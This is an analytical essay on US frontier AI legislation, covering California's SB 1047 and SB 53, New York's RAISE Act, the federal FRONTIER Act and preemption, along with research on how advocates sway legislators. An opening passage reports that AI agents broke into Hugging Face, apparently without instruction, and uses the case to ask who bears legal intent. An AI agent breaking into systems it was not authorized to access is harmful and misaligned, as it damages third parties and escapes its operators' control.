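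Frontier AI may have opened a gap in existing law. The main federal hacking law generally requires proof that someone acted knowingly or intentionally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and if nobody told them to, it isn't obvious who had the necessary intent. Victims can sue for negligence, but they need to know what the developer knew, and that information is usually held inside the company. A lawsuit also can't fully compensate for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

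The advocate and the skeptic can check the objection that existing law already covers AI by listing each duty in the bill and asking a lawyer whether a current law imposes it. If one does, the sponsor should drop that duty. This test is now harder for a federal bill to pass, because the skeptic can count the reporting duties in the California and New York laws as existing law. The list won't settle whether government should intervene before anyone has suffered harm.

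### Rules that favor large laboratories

When AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", as WLRN reports. Many skeptics would answer that the executives expect the rules to hurt their competitors more. In 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get rules that would damage start-ups.

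The objection that regulation favors large incumbents is economically sound. If compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million but only 0.01 percent for one earning $50 billion. A license that takes a year to obtain would give an even greater advantage to companies that already have one. CSIS notes that OpenAI openly supported licensing for frontier models in 2023.

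The state laws don't fit this account well, because they put their heaviest duties on the largest companies and do not require licenses. CSIS reports fierce opposition in New York to mandatory outside evaluation, a requirement that legislators removed from the RAISE Act before the governor signed it. SB 53 lost a similar requirement. This suggests that companies used their influence mainly to weaken the rules they would face, which is a reason to worry about a different kind of capture.

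An advocate doesn't have to defend the motives of companies that support a rule, because a selfish company can support a good one. It is more useful to examine how the rule affects their competitors. The sponsor can raise the revenue threshold or phase in duties for companies that have just crossed it. It is still unclear how the rule would affect a fast-growing challenger or a developer that releases its models for free. If these competitors would have kept prices low, a rule that discourages them could harm the public even though it exempts most start-ups.

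### Whether the government is competent

Mike Johnson thinks Congress understands AI less well than the companies do, and recent events support a similar doubt about the Commerce Department, which would enforce the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of smuggling chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, but it did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist until November 2026.

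The same department also has some of the government's best AI specialists. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to CSIS. Regulators can also learn. Sheehan writes that Chinese officials had only a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, but improved it through years of designing tests and reviewing the results.

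Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, have accepted the objection about expertise and tried to address it. According to Siasat's *US senators target China tech loopholes*, their BIS STRENGTH Act would let the bureau that enforces chip export controls hire up to 25 outside specialists at a time, for up to five years each. A frontier AI bill could give its agency similar hiring power, and delay the power to suspend a model until the agency has enough qualified staff.

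But hiring engineers won't stop a company from pressuring their superiors. Independent verifiers reduce the government's workload, but they may be lenient if the developer chooses and pays them. The rules are also hard to write well. When Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that focusing on the largest models could create a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The European AI Office can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, which helps, but this also gives officials more discretion. A skeptic who distrusts them may prefer a crude threshold that they can't change.

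### Rebuttal, concession and reframing

An advocate can respond to an objection by rebutting it, conceding part of it, or restating the case in terms of the legislator's own values. Most experiments on these approaches used members of the public.

In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians data to interpret in survey experiments. The politicians tended to read the data in line with their existing attitudes, and they relied on those attitudes more when given more evidence. In Lee's survey, by contrast, American officials shifted their views toward unwelcome evidence. The results may differ because Lee summarized what experts had concluded, while the Danish politicians had to interpret figures themselves. If so, a skeptical legislator is more likely to accept one clear finding than many statistics.

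The best evidence on conceding objections is Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of many persuasion experiments, which mostly tested students and other members of the public. Compared with messages that ignored an objection, messages that raised and answered it were more persuasive, and messages that raised it without answering it tended to be less persuasive. If legislators react the same way, an advocate who admits that a threshold misses small models should also explain how an amendment could cover them, or why the rule is still worthwhile.

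Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested reframing on ordinary Americans in *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015). Conservatives were more supportive of same-sex marriage after reading that gay Americans were proud and patriotic citizens than after reading an argument about fairness. An AI advocate might similarly discuss theft of model weights with a senator who cares about national security. But senators, unlike the study's participants, have to answer to party leaders and donors, so the effect on them could be smaller.

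Research on attitudes to AI regulation has also focused on the public. A 2024 study by Tobias Heinrich and Christopher Witko, summarized in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), found that describing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. In a seven-country experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people chose between policies with different features and, on average, preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. Their political ideology did not predict whether they supported regulation. This suggests that a skeptical legislator's voters may be less opposed than she thinks, but the experiment did not test any reply to her objections.

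None of these experiments compared all three approaches on legislators. Reframing carries an extra risk in Washington because aides from different offices talk to one another. An advocate who tells one office that a bill will help American companies beat China, and another that it will slow those companies down, may lose the support of both. She can choose which true reason to mention first, but she should be willing to give either office all of her reasons.

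## Changing the bill to win votes

A sponsor who lacks the votes for a bill can rewrite it. Some changes fix a flaw a skeptic found, while others give up part of what the sponsor wanted in return for support. California illustrates the difference because the same governor vetoed one frontier AI bill in 2024 and signed another in 2025.

### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it also covered versions of those models that someone else had spent at least $10 million modifying.

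The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan before training such a model and to be able to shut the model down completely. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and required yearly outside audits starting in 2026. Developers would have sent their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Companies renting out large amounts of computing power would also have had duties, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system.

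Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. In August 2024, Wiener accepted amendments that Anthropic and others suggested. He dropped a proposed separate regulator, removed the threat of perjury charges and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but the other large companies still opposed it.

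The main obstacle to SB 1047 was Governor Gavin Newsom, not the legislature. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, the Assembly passed the amended version 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the amendments 30 to 9. Overriding a veto would have taken 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received there, and California's legislature has not overridden a governor since about 1980. Wiener's August amendments had won over a company, but he needed Newsom's support.

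Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to how the bill chose its targets. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. It applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on empirical evidence about how AI was developing. Wiener replied that developers now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive.

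SB 53 began in January 2025 as a much smaller bill, about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the duties on developers in July, after a report from the expert group Newsom had announced with his veto. Both houses passed the bill by wide margins. This time Anthropic endorsed it outright, but Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a last-minute campaign against it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

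| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Objection the change met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Developer publishes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk | Nobody can say in advance which risks are unreasonable |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down before training it | Dropped | Bad fit for models whose developers give away the weights |
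| Liability | Attorney general can sue over harm | Fines of up to $1 million per violation of the law's own duties | Developers would pay for other people's misuse |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Dropped | Cost, and too few qualified auditors |
| Computing providers | Must check large customers | Dropped | Burden on cloud companies |
| Oversight | New state board | Existing state offices | More bureaucracy |
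| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days in most cases | Too little time to investigate |
| Company size | No revenue test | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Burden on start-ups |
| Updates | New rules from a state agency | Yearly recommendations to the legislature | Law would fall behind the technology |
| Federal overlap | No equivalent provision | Federal incident reports can count | Companies would report twice |

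SB 53's July version still required audits, but only from 2030, and legislators then removed the requirement altogether. The law kept SB 1047's whistleblower protection, which the California Governor's Office (2025) listed among the law's main features when Newsom signed it.

### The text and the political setting

The rewrite clearly mattered to Newsom, whose staff took part in it. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes a statement by Wiener thanking the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation".

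But SB 53 does not address the objection Newsom listed first in 2024. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test, so it still exempts small but dangerous models. Its duties also do not depend on where people use a model. Perhaps a crude threshold bothered Newsom less when the bill required developers to publish a plan rather than avoid unreasonable risk. Or perhaps he was always more worried about liability or the industry's reaction.

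Some supporters of SB 1047 thought the objection was wrong from the start. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi argued that if companies build dangerous systems unsafely, rules about how people use them will come too late, because nobody can enforce such rules on the users or the systems.

The political setting had also changed. In 2024, Newsom could point to the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks, though he wrote that a California-only approach might be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress". By September 2025, President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Congress had debated a moratorium on state laws without setting a national standard. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) referred to the lack of a federal framework and called the expert report a roadmap, so both conditions from his veto message, federal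 inaction and evidence, were now met.

California alone can't show which change mattered most, because the bill's text, the evidence and the federal setting all changed in the same year. New York offers a partial check because its governor decided after the federal setting had changed.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it through a "chapter amendment," a follow-up law that changes a bill the governor has just signed.

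The rewrite removed the ban, cut the maximum fines by 90 percent and made the disclosure requirements similar to SB 53's. New York kept its shorter reporting deadline, and its Department of Financial Services gained some power to write detailed rules. Hochul insisted on the weaker text even though no federal law was imminent. This suggests that the new political setting alone would not have saved SB 1047 in its original form.

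Illinois went further with SB 315, which its legislature had passed by early June 2026. The bill adds yearly independent audits to transparency provisions that *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes as substantially identical to California's. The sponsors could start from duties that two governors had accepted and that companies were already following in California, so opponents probably had less to fight about. Anthropic had also announced Mythos in April 2026, whose hacking abilities changed many officials' views of AI risk. However, neither fact shows why legislators in Illinois accepted audits when those in California and New York had removed them.

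The wording may have made the audits easier to accept. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence", but the law doesn't give any agency explicit power to define either phrase. The developer pays its own auditor. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI policy, expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble.

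### The federal bargain

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 to collect comments before introducing a bill. They argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan each made concessions. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which would have put almost nothing in their place. He then spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. To get Trahan's support, he agreed to safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed outside verifiers and $100 million a year for the federal AI testing center. Trahan, who wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to act, accepted a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

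That phrase caused much of the trouble. Supporters could read it as covering only the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thinks courts would read it more broadly and consider a law's practical effect, whatever its stated subject. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule on what chatbots may tell children could be struck down if a company could comply only by training its model differently.

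Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the AI safety advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the "floor on state AI legislation" into "a federal ceiling". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A compromise can easily draw opposition from several sides, because each side notices what it would lose.

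Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which changed the trade. The table compares the act with the June draft and with the outline that Trahan released on her own in November.

| Version | State laws it would displace | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Those specifically regulating AI development | Three years unless Congress renews it |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | No end date in the official summary |
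| Trahan's outline, November | Those less protective than the federal law | Full text not yet released |

The July version displaces far fewer laws, but apparently does so permanently. It protects state rules on minors, the people and businesses that use AI, and the government's own purchases. Rep. Trahan's office says the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. However, the clause bars states from imposing "new" obligations, and California's are already in force. Unless the sponsors clarify the word "new", a court might have to decide whether California's obligations survive.

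Some critics of the draft viewed the revised bill more favorably. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was less satisfied, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

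#### Who gains and who loses

Large developers would gain a single national standard for frontier safety. In exchange, they would accept audits, more detailed federal rules and heavier fines. A developer that published its safety plan 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, because the FRONTIER Act's penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day.

The emergency power to suspend a model would also protect the companies it restricts. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock notes that Anthropic got no due process. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under that procedure, a developer could demand a hearing,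 and the Secretary of Commerce would have to make a written finding before any final order and send every order to Congress.

State legislators would lose the most under the July text, along with anyone who expects them to act faster than Congress. States would keep their power over child safety and fraud but could no longer respond to a new catastrophic risk by requiring, for example, a testing report. Advocates of safety rules would also lose the option of state action, but they would gain federal licensing and oversight of outside auditors. Bullock argues that federal agencies have far more expertise and resources for such work than any state.

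The value of preemption to the industry is hard to estimate. Broadband Breakfast cites a calculation by the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI use. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to what companies would gain if Congress preempted three frontier laws.

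### Splitting the draft into separate bills

The June draft was 269 pages long and covered teacher training, research funding and cybersecurity as well as frontier models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Any of them could have delayed it, so the sponsors divided it by subject.

The House Science Committee approved its bills in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped that the Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and that the House would vote on a recombined package in December.

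Splitting a package lets the easy parts advance without waiting for the hard ones, but it also removes a reason to vote for the hard parts. A member who wants research money can support the funding bill and ignore the one on audits. Obernolte planned to recombine the bills after the committees had finished their work, which would restore the incentive if every committee finished in time.

As of December 2026, Congress has passed neither the package nor the FRONTIER Act, and the June draft was never introduced as a single bill. Lau and colleagues describe a Politico report that Trahan may advance her rewrite without Obernolte. She sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which Democrat Frank Pallone is in line to chair, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026).

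### A deal for the new Congress

Trahan's November outline would make federal law a floor that states could exceed. This might satisfy Carson and many Democrats, but it takes away most of what Obernolte was trading for. House Democrats can pass the bill without him in January, but it will also need votes from at least four Republican senators and probably Trump's signature.

A floor would also be hard to apply when a state law is stricter than the federal law in some ways and weaker in others. A 72-hour reporting deadline is clearly more protective than a 15-day one, but a state might require audits of more companies than the federal law does while letting those companies choose their own auditors. Congress would have to specify who decides whether such a law is more protective, and whether to compare whole laws or single provisions.

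At a December panel that Keith covered, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest protections that states had adopted. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said companies wanted a consistent national approach, not preemption "for its own sake." A federal law that adopted the strictest existing state rule on each point could meet both demands, because a company that obeyed it would also comply with every state's current laws. Butler and Schruers would still disagree about what states could add later.

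Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats seeking a deal might do well to align their proposals with the legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026. The framework called on Congress to protect children, prevent AI from raising electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. It also sought a "minimally burdensome national standard".

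None of those five goals concerns catastrophic risk, so Democrats could align with the framework mostly by adding provisions to a frontier bill, such as limits on what data centers cost other electricity customers. They could then present the result as partly the president's idea. But a broader bill would need to pass more committees, which is the problem Trahan and Obernolte avoided by splitting their draft. A minimally burdensome national standard also conflicts with letting states add their own burdens. Daniels himself warns that Democrats may struggle to align with the White House and still convince their constituents that the bill addresses all their concerns.

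### The main ways to change a bill

A sponsor can narrow a bill to the hazards that legislators agree about. Utah's Doug Fiefia proposes that Congress handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines while states keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, a division many Republicans might accept. But a sponsor who narrows a bill loses allies who care mainly about the hazards left out.

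A sponsor can easily answer the complaint about small firms with thresholds, but should also check how those thresholds can change later. The FRONTIER Act would let a new federal official raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This reassures start-ups that the rules won't spread to them. But if small models became as dangerous as Newsom feared, the agency could not cover them without a new act of Congress.

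Phased duties give companies and regulators time to prepare. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write its most important rules. If a law passed now requires audits from 2030, they will start unless somebody repeals the requirement. If legislators only promise to consider audits in 2030, the sponsor will need a new majority then to require them. A delayed duty is therefore more useful to a sponsor than a promise, although SB 53's delayed audits were dropped before they could test this.

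A sunset clause ends a provision on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so its effect depends on which provision it covers. Suppose Congress has a one in five chance of agreeing on any AI bill before that date. The provision then has about a four in five chance of lapsing, which would end the safety duties if the clause covered them, or give states their powers back if it covered preemption. The June draft put its time limit on preemption, which favored people who distrusted preemption. Fiefia was still not satisfied, saying that three years "is a lifetime in AI".

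A safe harbor protects a company from penalties or lawsuits if it follows a specified standard. SB 53 has a mild version, which lets developers meet its incident reporting duty through a suitable federal process. A broader one might protect a developer from negligence suits if it followed its own safety plan. Industry would welcome that, but victims could lose their right to compensation because of a plan the company wrote itself. The standard therefore has to be demanding enough to justify the protection.

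Preemption is the most valuable concession a federal sponsor can offer, and the hardest to take back. Bullock proposes that Congress displace state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports only where it replaces them with strong federal ones. He estimates that most AI safety advocates would then support the June draft or stay neutral. The July bill came close to this, but enough critics still objected that Trahan rewrote the preemption clause.

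A sponsor should find out whether a concession will win a vote before making it. She can ask a skeptic, "If we remove the liability section, will you vote for the bill?" A skeptic who says yes has made a commitment that others can hold him to. If he says only that the change would improve the bill, she should fix the section if it is flawed but not count on his vote. Sometimes no amendment will help. Fiefia's HB 286 resembled SB 53, with the same compute threshold, a $500 million revenue test and a 15-day deadline for incident reports, and the White House still told Utah's senators that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

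### Whether a weak first law is worth passing

Critics argue that these compromises leave laws too weak to matter. SB 53 does little to ensure that a safety framework is any good. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complied by publishing a document that describes its safety practices only in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand the detail that other developers provide. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.002 percent of yearly revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion.

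Legislators can also weaken a first law later. Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024. In May 2026, before its main duties had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement based mostly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. Both xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law. This suggests that opponents keep fighting after a law passes, especially when it is expensive to obey. It is less clear that they would work as hard to repeal a cheap one.

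Defenders reply that a modest law gives later legislators something to build on. Illinois added a reporting duty to its law on AI in job interviews two years after passing it. Frontier laws have also become stricter since SB 53, though so far mostly through new laws in other places. New York shortened the reporting deadline, and Illinois added audits. The June federal draft copied some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word, but it would also let officials set minimum standards for the documents companies publish, which could close the gap that xAI used.

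This is better evidence that a weak law can serve as a model than that legislators will later strengthen it. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but legislators can ignore them. Bullock sees the three state laws as foundations and expects stricter ones to follow as the risks become harder to deny. A skeptic could reasonably expect the opposite if the feared harms don't appear.

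Weakening a bill to win votes is riskier when the bill also preempts state law. When California passes a weak law, New York and Illinois can still try stronger ones, and Congress can copy whichever works. If Congress passes a weak law that displaces state rules, only Congress can strengthen it, and Congress passes AI laws far less often than the states do. For this reason, Bullock thought that passing the June draft unchanged would do more harm than good, even though he called it the best federal framework yet proposed. By his reasoning, a sponsor can accept weak duties or broad preemption, but should be very reluctant to accept both in the same bill.

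## Constituents, coalitions and opposing money

A legislator who has no objections left to a bill may still want to know whether constituents care about it. In 2026, the founder of a small volunteer coalition in Pittsburgh met a congressional aide who already worried that AI could cause human extinction and had urged the congressman he worked for to take the danger more seriously. The congressman kept answering that he needed to see that his constituents considered it a top priority.

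### Emails, phone calls and district polls

Daniel Bergan worked with a coalition for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire to test whether messages from constituents change legislators' votes. He randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition's email software sent supporters' messages to only one group. Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, reports that the emails significantly increased support on two pivotal votes. The gain was about 20 percentage points from an average of three emails per legislator, according to *Writing your representatives*, a review of this research on the Effective Altruism Forum.

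The true effect could be much smaller. With two groups of 60, a 20-point difference has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 38 points. New Hampshire is also unusual, because its House has 400 members who each represent only about 3,000 people. Three emails about one bill may be more than a member there normally gets.

In 2011, Bergan and Richard Cole ran a similar experiment with phone calls in Michigan, where a health coalition was campaigning for a law requiring public school districts to have anti-bullying policies. They randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm phoned voters, described the bill, and offered to put them straight through to their legislator's office. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole 2015) estimates that the calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote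 for the bill.

The number of calls made no detectable difference. Bergan (2015) suggests in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that state legislators hear from voters so rarely on most issues that a handful of calls may be enough to influence their votes. He also found no reliable difference in the effect between the parties or between safe and competitive districts. But he expects smaller effects on prominent or polarizing issues, and frontier AI is more prominent than anti-bullying policy was in 2011.

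The callers were real constituents, but the firm connected only those who agreed to support the bill. A legislator who treated 22 such calls as a fair sample of her district would have misjudged its views. An advocate who organizes calls should therefore say so if a legislator's office asks.

A poll gives a legislator a fairer picture of the district. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) reports an experiment conducted before a 2008 special session in New Mexico. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals, including a one-time tax rebate, and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted. The survey reached about 150 people per House district, for a margin of error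 of about eight points, so it was most informative where opinion was lopsided.

In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2016) withdrew his earlier claim that the New Mexico legislators had influenced like-minded colleagues, nearly doubling the effect. Because of a coding error, his analysis had treated all the legislators as equally like-minded. Butler and Nickerson's finding did not depend on that analysis, but their experiment no longer supports the idea that an advocate can influence several legislators by informing one.

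A larger project had much less success with polling data. For *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 state legislators to use a free website that estimated opinion in their districts on eight issues, including abortion, background checks for gun buyers and the minimum wage. After several emails and a round of phone calls, 11 percent of the legislators had opened the data in the first experiment. Only 2.3 percent did so in the second.

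Legislators who looked at the data were no better at judging what their constituents thought. In the first experiment, legislators' estimates of local support were off by about 18 points on average, whether or not they had received the district figures. But only 55 of the 256 legislators who opened the site answered the follow-up survey, so the researchers could not rule out that the data reduced the error by as much as a third. The experiment is strong evidence that most legislators will ignore such a website, but weaker evidence that the data are useless to those who read them.

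### Why the results differ

Several differences between the experiments could explain the results, and no study has separated them.

The New Mexico legislators were about to vote on the proposals in the survey, and few would have had a long record on a one-time rebate. Kalla and Porter's website covered national disputes on which most legislators had already taken sides, and was not linked to any upcoming vote. Legislators also had to log in to see the website's figures, while Butler and Nickerson sent legislators their survey results.

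The researchers also measured different outcomes. Butler and Nickerson looked at votes, while Kalla and Porter asked legislators to estimate public opinion and say how they would vote. In the first website experiment, legislators' stated votes already matched the majority view in their districts about 80 percent of the time, which left limited room for the data to improve the match.

Unlike a poll, a phone call also shows that a voter cares enough to act and might remember the vote at the next election. A legislator can respond to that without changing her estimate of what the whole district thinks.

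Some legislators may also resist correction because they assume that voters share their views. *Understanding and reducing biases in elite beliefs about the electorate* calls this social projection and adds that politicians' social circles can distort their picture of the public. A legislator who dislikes AI regulation may therefore underestimate local support for it, and an enthusiastic sponsor may overestimate that support.

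The most promising combination for an AI campaign is a short district poll about a particular bill, delivered to the legislator's office shortly before a vote, and a few calls from constituents who can explain why they care. No experiment has yet tested this combination on frontier AI rules.

Congress is harder to influence than a state legislature. *Writing your representatives* cites a study in which congressional offices typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. Twenty-two calls over two weeks would have been about 1 percent of the messages an office received in that time. The review scales up the state results by population, halves the effect again because Congress gets more attention, and estimates that 19,000 messages would give a campaign a 1 percent chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress. That figure is largely a guess, because nobody has tested whether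 the effect shrinks in proportion to population.

Sending more messages may not help. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* points out that a group can now produce 10,000 emails for about the cost of 100. Form letters have flooded offices, so staff have had to find new ways to interpret them. *High-Volume Messaging 'No Longer Works'*, the Public Affairs Council's summary of this research, warns campaigners that the more emails legislators receive, the less seriously they take them.

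ControlAI's experience in Britain is consistent with this. Its UK subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, and the emails alone led an estimated five to ten parliamentarians to sign its statement calling for binding regulation. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature. After a meeting, about half of the parliamentarians who did not already support the campaign signed. These figures come from a comparison of British campaigns co-written by lgonza, a member of the volunteer group Torchbearer Community. The comparison is not independent, because the group works with ControlAI and some ControlAI staff helped found it. People who accept a meeting may also be easier to persuade than those who only get emails.

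Mass letter-writing can still contribute to a larger campaign. Friends of the Earth got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs about climate change after 2005 and built a coalition of more than 100 organizations. The government included a climate bill in its program 18 months after the campaign began. But voters already widely accepted that the climate was changing, and this example cannot show how much the letters contributed.

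### Persuading supporters to act

The most alarming argument for AI regulation may not be the best one for getting people to call their legislators. Magee describes two experiments in which Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed a total of 101,451 people about climate change. Some emails added a warning about threats to the reader's food supply or health. These warnings increased support for environmental policy but reduced petition signing, by 15 percent for the food warning and 13 percent for the health warning. In a later experiment, an email about the health benefits of clean energy increased signatures, while one about current harm to health reduced them.

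Extinction is a very different threat from worse food or ill health, so these results may not carry over to AI. They suggest that a campaign should test whether its messages change what people do as well as what they believe. For example, it could send some people an email about losing control of AI and others an email about what an audit would achieve, then count how many in each group phone their representative.

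Personal contact seems to help more reliably. In an experiment by Hahrie Han, a health care group emailed its members asking them to sign a pledge. After a standard email, 3.7 percent signed, compared with 8.9 percent when the email mentioned their past contact with the group and 11 percent when it quoted their earlier survey answers. A local group that remembers why a teacher or nurse first became interested in AI could make a similar appeal.

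### What the polls do not settle

Most Americans want some restraint on AI. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, and the Associated Press reports overwhelming support for the government making human control of AI a priority. In the November exit poll, most voters rated AI and data centers as important to their vote. After that poll, Lau and colleagues concluded that the public seemed to have given lawmakers a mandate to act on AI.

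None of these answers amounts to support for the FRONTIER Act. People who think AI is moving too fast might want a pause, limits on chatbots for children, protection for their jobs or no new data center nearby. Some may want less AI but distrust the federal officials who would regulate it. Poll respondents also seldom have to weigh a rule against its drawbacks.

Voters who favor a bill may not base their vote on it. Suppose 64 percent of a district favors a bill requiring audits and 36 percent opposes it. If 3 percent of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, but 10 percent of the opponents would, the legislator gains 1.9 percent of the electorate by backing the bill and loses 3.6 percent. Opposing a popular bill could be the safer choice. If supporters were as likely as opponents to change their vote, she would gain more votes than she lost by backing it.

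A more useful poll would describe one duty and its likely cost, give the best argument against it, and then ask whether a legislator's position on the duty would affect the respondent's vote. The advocate should share the result even if support falls. A poll that gives only the arguments in favor will not convince a skeptic's staff, who read many such polls.

Campaigns that mobilize the public may also seek something other than the bill being considered. In December 2026, a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development. A senator who gets calls demanding a halt learns that some voters are worried, but not whether yearly audits would satisfy them. She might even conclude that voting for audits would please nobody.

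### How the moratorium on state laws failed

The fight over state AI laws in 2025 is the clearest case of outside groups and skeptical legislators defeating a measure that the technology industry wanted. On 22 May, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have opposed it.

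Republican leaders used a procedure called reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium to require states that wanted certain federal broadband funds to stop enforcing their AI laws.

Opposition to the moratorium grew through June. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already objected, and 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed a letter against it. Seventeen Republican governors also signed a letter opposing it. Child-safety groups feared losing laws on chatbots and social media, while musicians wanted to keep laws against AI imitations of their voices.

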